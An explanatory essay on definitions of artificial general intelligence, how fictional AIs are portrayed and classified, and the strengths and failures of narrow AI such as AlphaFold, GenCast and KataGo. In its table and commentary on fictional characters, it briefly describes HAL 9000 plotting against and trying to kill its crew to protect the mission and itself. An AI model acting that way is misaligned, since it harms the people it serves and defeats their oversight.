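# Fictional robots and artificial general intelligence: what the stories assume and how near such machines are

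## What is artificial general intelligence, and how does it differ from narrow AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people do, at about human level. It need not look like a person, though in popular fiction it very often does. C-3PO in *Star Wars* and Data in *Star Trek* have humanlike bodies and can converse, learn, plan and give advice. A common argument is that such machines are unlikely to appear because engineers build real AI for single tasks. The strength of this argument depends partly on what "general" means, and people use the word in different ways.

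Narrow AI, the opposite of AGI, is a system built or trained for one task or a small fixed set of tasks. The AI researchers Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, gave chess, medical diagnosis, driving and algebra as typical specialities. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not have played draughts. Goertzel (2007) contrasted it with a machine that learns a new game by example and works out the rules for itself, or that picks up a new language and customs as a person does after moving abroad. A practical sign of narrowness, according to Goertzel (2023) in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, is that a human generally has to reprogram or reconfigure the system when the task or setting changes slightly.

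Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all fields. People often confuse it with AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or something about souls and consciousness (Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, September 2026). The early AGI researchers did expect machines to surpass human ability, since they saw nothing special about the human level. But a machine that could do everything an ordinary adult can do at a desk, and no better, would be an AGI while remaining far from superintelligence.

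### Breadth and skill

Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, which is separate from how well it does any one of them. A pocket calculator is very good at arithmetic but has little generality, while an early language model could attempt many kinds of tasks, though often poorly.

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numerical weights. Its developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, adjusting the weights slightly at each step to improve its predictions. They then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

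A calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any human, but it can only do arithmetic, and making it faster would not bring it any closer to writing a letter. Beating every human at one task is therefore no evidence of general intelligence. Early language models could attempt almost any task that someone could put into words, such as a letter, a translation, a recipe or a sum, though they did much of it badly. Silly mistakes are therefore no proof that a system is narrow. Musser describes the calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as barely articulate yet general.

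*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems as narrow or general and grades each by how its performance compares with people's. It is the best-known attempt to put both scales on one chart.

| Level | Compared with people | Narrow examples | General examples, as rated in September 2023 |
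|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | The chess engine Stockfish, the protein-structure program AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

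A general system's grade is the minimum level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged chatbots "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics, and so gave them the lower grade overall. This unevenness, often called jaggedness, makes any single rating of a system's "level" somewhat rough.

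The original chart lists calculators under "No AI", which makes them an awkward example. But whether the word "AI" covers calculators doesn't affect the contrast between narrow and general systems, and the chess engine Stockfish could serve as the example instead.

A more serious complaint is that "narrow or general" allows only two categories, while breadth comes in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this objection in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and replaced the pair with five levels of generality, based on the breadth of tasks that a system masters. The objection seems right, and Goertzel had said something similar years before. Nothing in the real world is general without limit, including humans. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that most people estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract but much better when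 the same problem concerns a familiar social situation.

Standards for AGI also differ in which people a machine has to equal, so the same system could meet one and fail another. The percentiles in the table refer to adults who already have the skill being tested, so a machine's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate English speakers. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a lower bar, a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would test a system on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and report the share of the sample that it beats on each. A 2025 definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

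The disagreement that matters most for later arguments is over whether generality means having many skills or being able to acquire them. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, an early essay in the Kurzweil Library, the AGI researcher Peter Voss argues firmly that a general intelligence is marked by its capacity to gain and improve knowledge and skills, not by the stock it already has. Language models are hard to classify on that view. Agüera y Arcas counts even the early ones as general, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Goertzel called the models of 2023 "closed-scope" because their range, though wider than any individual's, consisted of the kinds of task that people had already written about on the internet. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, but they differ on whether a very wide fixed range of skills counts as generality.

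### Where the terms came from

The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted thinking machines and saw no need for the word "general". By the account of Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction that its author still updates, the ambitious early projects failed, and in the 1970s and 1980s mainstream researchers moved to specific problems and special-purpose solutions. The old goal became slightly disreputable. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines, and Pennachin and Goertzel complained that colleagues treated such work like the building of a perpetual motion machine. (They answered that physics rules out perpetual motion and does not rule out AGI.)

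Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used "strong AI" for machines that match or exceed human intelligence and "narrow AI" for specialised ones, according to Proulx's (2007) summary of Goertzel's reply to Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Goertzel believed he had picked up "narrow AI" from one of Kurzweil's books. He kept that term but dropped "strong AI", for two reasons he gives in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. The natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed a needless insult to the makers of something like Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had already given "strong AI" a different meaning, to do with whether a computer really has a mind.

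Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel knew the title would cause trouble, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", though Goertzel did not love it. It later emerged that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article about military technology, to describe systems that could rival the human brain and be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. But the book did more to spread the term. About 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006, and because the mainstream had little interest, they started their own conference series in 2008 and a journal in 2009.

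### The definition in OpenAI's charter

Companies adopted the term later. The most influential corporate definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because one could in principle measure whether a system meets it. It does not specify how the machine works inside.

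The definition in OpenAI's charter also leaves open whether manual work counts. Nursing, plumbing, cooking and bricklaying are all economically valuable, and no program can do them without some kind of body. If they count, whether software alone could qualify depends on the word "most", and so on what share of valuable work people do at a desk. The charter gives no rule for measuring that share, which could be by hours, wages or number of jobs. Morris and colleagues noted that the wording might imply robotics, but concluded that OpenAI probably did not intend it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant by a sentence written three years earlier. A shorter definition in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", does suggest that manual work is not required, but it is a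 different and vaguer definition.

Another difficulty is that some abilities that are part of intelligence have no clear price. A machine might also be able to do a job that law or custom keeps it from doing, so Morris and colleagues would judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.

Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions shift to suit the finances of the companies claiming to build it. The first claim is hard to deny. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that two executives who announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived named no definition or test. But a vague term can still be useful. Goertzel makes a comparison with biology, where there is no agreed definition of life but biologists study viruses anyway. Because the term is vague, "AGI is near" and "AGI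 is far off" may both be true if the speakers mean different things by AGI.

### Intelligence, a body, goals and consciousness

Fictional robots tend to combine general intelligence with other human traits. Data also has a body and desires, and whether he has an inner life is the subject of several episodes. Some definitions of AGI follow the fiction. *The Language Labyrinth* (Rehak, 2021) describes the goal as human-like intelligence "including perception, agency, consciousness, intentions and maybe even emotions", names Data, HAL 9000 and the Terminator as examples, and remarks that AGI exists only in such stories. Pennachin and Goertzel also wrote of software with its own worries and feelings. Someone who uses such a definition will think AGI much more remote than someone who requires only competent intellectual work, even if they agree on every fact about existing machines.

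General intelligence does not by definition require a body. Legg's early formulation concerned the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a condition of AGI. Others, however, have included physical tasks in their criteria. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, listed greasing a car among the things a generally intelligent machine would do, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. The psychologist Gary Marcus has proposed cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen as a test, similar to the "coffee test" of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A machine can also have a body without general intelligence, as factory arms do. A machine might have to act in the physical world to learn some of what people know about it.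 In that case a body would be part of the route to AGI, even if the definition did not require one.

A machine is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that machine. Searle's "strong AI" was a related claim, that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind". Researchers have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious, which is partly why Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition of AGI. They define AGI by what a system can accomplish, which researchers can test, so an AGI in their sense might or might not be conscious.

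Goals are the easiest of the four to confuse with intelligence, because a clever machine that works towards something looks as if it wants it. A chess engine works towards checkmate because its programmers chose that goal. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a robot. Asked to book a flight, it searches, compares and pays. "Highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter requires at least this much ability to work unsupervised, which is still far from having wants of its own. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, from tool to consultant to collaborator and eventually to independent agent, and they stress that designers may give a very capable system little freedom to act. Burnell and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. Their ten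 faculties cover only what it can do, and they leave the testing of tendencies to other work.

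## Are most fictional AIs robots with general intelligence?

C-3PO and Data both have general intelligence and a humanlike body, but science fiction also contains ship's computers, talking cars, mindless war machines and networks that run entire societies. Several researchers have collected and classified fictional AIs, and they found that most have a body of some kind, though fewer look human. Whether most have general intelligence depends a good deal on how the researcher defined it and on whether the characters come from novels or from the screen.

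### A scored sample of 115 characters

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues made the most detailed attempt in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022). To study how the public pictures AI, they asked specialists to choose the characters. After online discussions with 15 members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, they picked seven of them, six critics and a writer, to work on the list of 115 AIs. The oldest is a cyborg in a 1912 story by the Czech writer Jaroslav Hašek, and the newest, from a 2019 Japanese story, has a slime mould as its controller.

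The researchers then scored each character on traits such as generality, consciousness, language, physical presence and human shape, using a five-point scale from 0 to 1. For human shape, an animal-like machine got 0.25, and one with a human part such as a neck or a hand got 0.75. Two experts did the scoring and agreed closely (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers defined generality as the versatility of the AI's capabilities but didn't explain what a character had to do to earn a 0.5 or a 1, so those scores are harder to interpret than the ones for shape.

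Finally, the researchers used a statistical method that puts characters with similar scores together, and they settled on four groups:

- Human-like characters, such as Astro Boy and several of the robots in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*.
- Machines, which are inflexible automatic devices for one purpose, anything from babysitting to weaponry.
- Helpers, mostly vehicles and equipment with minds of their own. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, belongs here, as does Yukikaze, a Japanese combat aircraft.
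- Infrastructure, meaning networked systems that typically manage facilities. Skynet in the *Terminator* films is the best-known example.

| Group | Characters | Generality | Physical presence | Human shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 46 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Machine | 18 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Helper | 26 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Weighted mean | 115 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

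The bottom row does not appear in the paper but follows from its figures. Each group's score counts in proportion to the group's size, so the mean for generality is (46 × 0.41 + 18 × 0.04 + 26 × 0.34 + 25 × 0.79) ÷ 115, or about 0.42. (At one point the paper's text gives the helpers' generality as 0.24 instead of 0.34. That would lower the mean to about 0.40.)

The common picture is largely right that fictional AIs have bodies. Physical presence averages 0.88, and even the networks score 0.61. However, only 46 of the 115 characters (40%) fall in the human-like group, and the helpers have almost no human features.

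The picture is less accurate about generality. The networks score highest in the sample, nearly twice as high as the human-like characters, but have the least physical presence. The difference between the human-like characters (0.41) and the helpers (0.34) was not statistically significant, so characters with humanlike bodies were not reliably more versatile than those built as aircraft or cars.

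The low figure for human-like characters is surprising, since Osawa and colleagues describe this group as performing general tasks "just as humans do". One reason may be that so many of these robots have a fixed job. Housework was the most common, with 11 cases, followed by outdoor labour with five. A scorer could reasonably give a robot butler a low mark because it does one job, or a high mark because that job includes cooking, mending, answering the door and calming a child. The characters in this group also varied widely, but they shared language (0.97) and consciousness (0.85) much more consistently. By the same weighted calculation, the whole sample averages about 0.77 for language and 0.72 for consciousness, both well above its 0.42 for generality.

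The mix has also changed over time. Every infrastructure AI in the sample dates from 1970 or later, which makes sense because writers needed some idea of a computer network before they could imagine one with a mind. In the study's breakdown by period, human-like characters outnumber infrastructure 32 to 14 between 1946 and 1995, but infrastructure leads 11 to 7 after 1995. The numbers are small and the paper's totals for each period don't quite agree, but the shift toward infrastructure is plausible.

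These shares don't show how common each type is in science fiction, because the experts chose characters for variety. Where several characters were alike, they kept the original and left out the imitations, so a hundred copies of Astro Boy would count once. This probably makes human-like robots look rarer than they are. The sample is also mostly Japanese and American (55 and 52 of the 115), and 93 of the characters first appeared in novels. Very few came from film and television, where most people meet fictional robots.

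### Characters on the screen

*Gendered AI* (2019), a survey by the designer Chris Noessel on his blog Sci-fi interfaces, sorts screen AIs into narrow, general and super, and finds that the "overwhelming majority" have general intelligence. It covers 327 characters in films and television programmes from *Metropolis* (1927) to *Upgrade* (2018). Noessel acknowledges that the list favours well-known titles available in English and that the coding reflects his own judgement.

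Much of the apparent contradiction between this and the Osawa scores comes from different definitions of generality. Noessel counts an AI as general if its knowledge, memory, thinking and learning are like a human's. In Sci-fi interfaces' *Evaluating strong AI interfaces in sci-fi*, he describes general AIs as computer versions of people and gives C-3PO as his example. C-3PO qualifies easily if generality means having a certain kind of mind, but much less easily if it means doing many different things, because he spends most of his time translating. AI researchers disagree about generality in much the same way.

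Another reason is that people who survey fictional AIs collect characters, and a machine with a single function rarely becomes a character. Noessel remarks that narrow AI makes up a small fraction of what is *essential to the plots*. Science fiction is full of automatic doors, autopilots and targeting computers, but audiences hardly notice them. The high share of general minds therefore partly reflects which machines people choose to list.

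The most famous fictional AIs vary in form. *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (Hermann, 2021) cites a representative survey in which Germans named the best-known and most influential AIs of science fiction. The Terminator, R2-D2, KITT, Data, Agent Smith from *The Matrix* and Sonny from the film *I, Robot* ranked highest. All six have humanlike traits or superhuman powers, but only three are robots in human form. KITT is a talking car, R2-D2 is a squat machine on legs that communicates in beeps, and Agent Smith is a program inside a simulated world.

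Many AIs in films are also more like institutions than people. In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) used software to group passages from the synopses of 113 films by similar vocabulary. About 49% of the text the software could classify fell into two groups in which AI is an individual ally or enemy, as in *Star Wars* and *Terminator*. Another 20% fell into two groups in which AI is a system that governs people or serves a government, such as the defence computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. These percentages are shares of text, so films with longer synopses count for more, and the researchers did not record whether each AI had a body or how broad its abilities were.

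The common picture of AI as a robot with general intelligence is fairly accurate for famous screen robots, though not for fictional AI as a whole. Oliveira and Yadollahi analysed 34 films and franchises with social robots and found that the robots often moved easily through complicated social settings and did a variety of human jobs, unlike the popular commercial robots of the time.

### Why stories use human bodies

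Writers give many fictional AIs a human form, even though a fictional mind can exist in a ship or a network. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, gives three reasons. It draws on four workshops with more than 150 scientists, literary scholars, journalists and others, and concentrates on the English-speaking West.

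One reason is that people, at least in the West, widely regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so when they imagine another intelligent being they start from the human form, as they did with gods, angels and demons. Another is that fictional machines often do human work, and people naturally picture them as metal versions of the workers they replace. In Homer's *Iliad*, the smith-god Hephaestus has golden attendants that do the work of servants, and C-3PO works as a translator and diplomat. The last reason is that film and television need bodies to show, and having a human play the machine is the easiest way to put it into a human drama.

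Sci-fi interfaces adds that a line of dialogue identifying a normal-looking actor as a robot is much cheaper than a costume, a puppet or special effects. Noessel also suggests that audiences read emotion better in a human face, and that actors prefer to use their own. *2001* uses the opposite effect by giving HAL an unblinking lens, which has no expression for viewers to read.

The demands of filming cannot fully explain why fictional AIs have bodies, because the Osawa sample consists mostly of novels and still scores 0.88 for physical presence. They may better explain why the bodies are human in shape. A novelist can make a fighter aircraft a major character by reporting its thoughts or messages, while a director needs something to show the audience.

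The Royal Society's counterexamples fit this explanation, as all three come from written fiction. In E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops*, humanity depends on a vast distributed system and worships it until it breaks down. The AI in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) runs on a mainframe and can present itself as several personalities, male and female. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent AIs called Minds govern a civilisation. These machines are at least as general as any android, and none of them depends on a human body.

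Older legends also separated robot bodies from general intelligence. Talos, a bronze giant, did little besides patrol Crete and throw stones at intruders. The medieval scholar Roger Bacon supposedly made a bronze head that had no body but could answer any question.

### What four characters can do

Readers can't easily judge whether machines "like those in fiction" are unlikely without knowing what the machines would have to do. Four well-known characters cover most of the range of abilities that fictional machines have.

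Asimov wrote several household robots. The earliest, Robbie, is a nursemaid who cannot speak. Andrew, in *The Bicentennial Man* (1976), is a better match for the usual idea. He begins as a family's servant, turns out to have a gift for carving wood, earns money from it, and eventually goes to court for his freedom. (Asimov makes Andrew an accident. The manufacturer dislikes such unpredictability and builds its later robots to keep more strictly to their intended work, so there is an argument about narrow and general machines inside the story itself.)

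C-3PO has a stiff golden body and specializes in language and etiquette. HAL runs the spacecraft *Discovery*, talks and plays chess with its crew, and later tries to kill them. His only body is the ship, including its cameras, doors and small pods with mechanical arms. Data is a starship officer who is stronger than any human and can do nearly every job on board.

| Ability | Andrew | C-3PO | HAL 9000 | Data | What it requires |
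|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | Yes | Yes, in millions of languages | Yes | Yes, though idioms puzzle him | Breadth |
| Common sense | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with gaps about people | Breadth |
| Planning | Pursues a legal case for years | Little | Runs a mission and plots against the crew | Takes command at times | Breadth, outside fixed problems |
| Handling objects | Housework and carving | Little | Only through the ship's equipment | Almost anything a person can handle | A body, and breadth for unfamiliar objects |
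| Learning on the job | Carving, later history and science | Some | Little shown | Constantly | Breadth |
| Own goals | Freedom, then recognition as a human | Mainly to stay out of danger | To protect the mission and himself | To become more human | Neither |
| Feelings | Says he enjoys carving | Worries constantly | Says he is afraid | Has none at first | Neither |

**Open conversation** means talk that may turn to any subject without warning. A narrow system can take a pizza order, but it fails when the customer mentions a death in the family. A machine doesn't need a body to converse, since conversation works by telephone or text.

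**Common sense** is the everyday knowledge that people seldom state, for example that a dropped glass will probably break, or that someone who is crying may not want to hear a joke. It must be broad because everyday situations require many kinds of knowledge at once. A body might help a machine acquire common sense, but is not part of the ability.

**Planning** is a borderline case. A chess program can plan very well and still be extremely narrow, because the rules fix every possible move in advance. HAL has no such list of moves when he plots against the crew. He has to combine what he knows about spacecraft, the mission and what two particular men are likely to believe.

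**Handling objects** requires a body, or at least an arm, but not always broad intelligence. Factory arms, for example, work without it. Andrew's housework is much more demanding because kitchens differ and families leave things in odd places, so it requires both a capable body and a mind broad enough to direct it. C-3PO is a poor example of such a robot because he shuffles and rarely picks anything up.

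**Learning on the job** means picking up a new task from instruction, example or practice after the robot has been built. This comes closest to what Peter Voss meant by general intelligence. Data does it constantly, as when he learns to dance, paint and make small talk. The films show C-3PO doing it less, though he says he is no good at telling stories and later captivates a village of Ewoks with one.

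**Own goals** are goals that nobody assigned. Fictional AIs usually have them. Servile machines are the exception in Noessel's survey, and Sci-fi interfaces describes most screen AIs as having as much free will as people. But goals are separate from intelligence, so a machine could have its own goals without having general intelligence or a body.

**Feelings** do not follow from broad intelligence or a body either, at least by definition. Data is the clearest example, because he has a complete body and a wide-ranging mind but insists for years that he feels nothing. A machine that converses well can describe a fear whether or not it has one. In *2001*, when an interviewer asks about HAL's emotions, one of the astronauts replies that HAL acts as though they were genuine, but that nobody can truthfully say whether they are.

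Of the seven abilities, only handling objects needs a body, while four or five need breadth. A machine without hands could match HAL in nearly every respect that matters to the plot, and one that handles objects very well could still lack the other six abilities. Researchers can test the first five abilities fairly directly by giving a machine a conversation to hold, a plan to make or a sink full of dishes to wash. Goals are harder to establish from behaviour, and feelings harder still.

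A fair comparison should also leave out superhuman abilities, such as Data's speed at calculation and C-3PO's knowledge of millions of languages, since general intelligence does not require them.

### What the stories do to expectations

Hermann argues that it is a mistake to treat such characters as forecasts. In her account, writers start from the wish to tell a dramatic story and then invent the sort of AI it needs. A plot about a machine that longs to be human, for example, needs a machine that has desires. She reads Data as a figure for anyone who seeks acceptance as an equal, and she cites a reading of HAL as an organisation that cannot admit its own flaws and blames "human error". Even Asimov's Three Laws, which forbid his robots to harm people, are devices that produce plots by going wrong.

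This explanation of where the characters' abilities come from is convincing, and it agrees with the Royal Society's reasons for their bodies. The number of stories about androids is therefore not evidence for or against androids being built. Writers also sent people to the Moon for dramatic reasons, and people later went there. If the traits of fictional robots reflect the needs of drama, we can learn almost nothing from the stories about what engineers can build, and a sceptic has to base the case against such machines on something else.

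Hermann also argues that fictional AI goes far beyond real technology and distracts from present harms such as surveillance and discrimination. She may well be right about the distraction, but the gap between fiction and technology has changed since 2021. She quotes a House of Lords committee, which complained in 2018 that popular culture would lead a non-specialist to picture AI as a humanoid robot or at least a "highly intelligent, disembodied voice" that could help with a range of tasks. The committee considered this a misconception, but the second description now roughly fits an ordinary chatbot with speech turned on.

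Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, provide some evidence of how far the stories shape what people expect. They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom was studying science or technology. Half of the interviews took place in 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however improbable, and asked separately what the student thought would really happen.

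Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had referred to it. Students easily described bad futures by mentioning *Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and about a third used a title as shorthand without explaining further. Their descriptions of good futures were mostly brief and vague, such as better healthcare or less drudgery. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories.

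However, students who borrowed plots from films did not necessarily believe them. Only two students thought science fiction highly realistic, and only six thought it entirely unrealistic. Students typically thought that the films exaggerate something true. They tended to place the dramatic scenarios 100 or 200 years away but considered modest help around the house achievable, and some pictured robots that would wash the dishes, cook and clean. Yet those chores require the one ability on the list that needs a body, as well as a fair breadth of ability.

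The sample is small and unrepresentative, and the two waves consisted of different people, so the study cannot show how common these attitudes are. It does suggest that fiction could make people too sceptical. Vicsek and Pinter point out that people may dismiss a real concern about AI because it resembles a film plot. Arguing that general-purpose machines are unlikely because they belong to science fiction would be an example of this.

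Direct experience of AI seems to have weakened the films' influence on students. In the first wave, many had encountered nothing more advanced than an assistant like Siri, which several did not consider real AI, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas. By the second wave, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about jobs and misinformation. Some felt that using these systems had shown them how much the films exaggerated, while others found the films more believable because machines could already speak so fluently. Students' views on creativity changed most. In 2021–22 they often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, if ever. Three years later that assumption had largely disappeared, and some worried that AI was already taking over artists' work.

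## What can narrow AI systems do, and where do they fail?

Before chatbots, most of the AI that people used did one job, such as identifying the faces in a photo album. Plenty of AI still works that way, and some of it outperforms every human expert at its task. How engineers build these systems explains most of their strengths and also their odder mistakes.

### How engineers make a face recogniser

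Suppose a company wants software that can name its 500 employees from photographs. It collects perhaps 50 photos of each employee and labels every photo with the right name. Training a system on labelled examples like these is called supervised learning. The computer stores each photo as a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. A neural network uses its adjustable weights to multiply and add these numbers through many layers, and produces 500 scores, one for each name.

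A standard formula then turns the scores into shares. If the score for name *k* is *z*ₖ, its share is

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) ÷ [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*₅₀₀)]

The shares are all positive and add up to 1. If the only names are Ana, Ben and Chloe, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the program outputs "Ana".

If the photo shows Ben, the training program calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the share that the correct name received, which here is −ln 0.24, or about 1.4. If Ben's share had been 0.9, the penalty would have been about 0.1. The program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the penalty, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It goes through all the photos this way many times. The developers then measure accuracy on photos they kept out of the training.

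Because the shares always add up to 1, this network returns an employee's name for any picture, including one of a stranger or a teapot. Its designers can set it to give no answer when the highest share is low, but networks of this kind sometimes give a name a high share for an image unlike anything in their training. Commercial face recognisers also do only one task, comparing faces, but they usually replace the last step. They convert each face into a list of numbers and compare it with stored lists, so an operator can add a new person without retraining and the system can report that nobody matches.

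An essay on HackerNoon points out that a face recogniser has no information about the people it names, or about people in general, such as that they eat, sleep at night and see with their eyes. For the network, "Ben" is just a position on a list. Nobody can ask it whether Ben looks tired, because it accepts only pictures and outputs only names. The essay adds that the recogniser could not tell a dog from an elephant. Engineers could probably reuse most of its weights for that task, as is common practice, but they would need to train it further on labelled pictures of dogs and elephants.

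### Four systems and their results

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does in the body. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 shapes that laboratories had already worked out, then entered it in a 2020 contest whose organisers used newly measured proteins and kept their shapes secret. Jumper and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

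But proteins move, and AlphaFold usually predicts a single shape. The paper that introduced AlphaFold 3, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson et al., 2024), describes a family of enzymes that stay open until another molecule binds to them and then close. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape whether or not the molecule was present.

Weather forecasting suits supervised learning because nobody has to write the labels. The correct forecast for each day is the weather recorded on the next. DeepMind trained GenCast on four decades of weather data and tested it on weather from 2019. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, found it more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. GenCast produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip, while conventional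 systems need a supercomputer to calculate the physics of the atmosphere.

AI forecasts are weaker for weather that breaks records. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that several other AI models did worse than a European physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models tended to underestimate how extreme the weather would be, and their errors were larger when it broke the record by more. That makes sense, since by definition the local training data contain nothing as extreme.

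In medicine, the best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening led by Kristina Lång. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to screening in which AI scored each scan for risk and usually only one radiologist read the low-risk scans. Radiologists still made the decisions. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. In results published in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that AI did no worse on this measure. Because the trial used one AI product with one make of scanner in one part of Sweden, it cannot show how well the software would work elsewhere.

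Programs for board games can produce their own training data by playing against themselves. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program purely to exploit KataGo's mistakes, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Its main method is to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

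This is a strange way for a superhuman player to lose, and it limits what "superhuman" means for a narrow system. KataGo's results against people are valid, but they measure its strength only in the positions that normally come up in games.

### Accidental cues and changed conditions

Training adjusts a network in whatever way lowers its penalty for errors. If an irrelevant detail happens to go with the right answer in the training data, the network may come to rely on it.

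Zech and colleagues documented a clear case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They used about 158,000 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and Indiana University. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. They showed that a network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from with over 99.9% accuracy. Scanners, image processing and the small metal markers that technicians put in the picture all vary between hospitals.

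A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well by recognising the hospital. The researchers measured how well this worked with a score called AUC, the chance that a system ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| What ranked the X-rays | Where they came from | AUC |
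|---|---|---|
| The hospital's name alone | Mount Sinai and NIH | 0.861 |
| The trained network | Mount Sinai and NIH | 0.931 |
| The trained network | Indiana | 0.815 |

Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at a single lung, would score 0.861. This shortcut was useless in Indiana, where all the images came from one place, and the network's score fell. The Indiana figure is imprecise because few patients there had pneumonia (the plausible range is about 0.75 to 0.89), and the table doesn't show exactly how much of the 0.931 came from recognising hospitals. Still, the results show that the usual test on held-out images is not enough, because those images came from the same two hospitals and the shortcut worked on them too.

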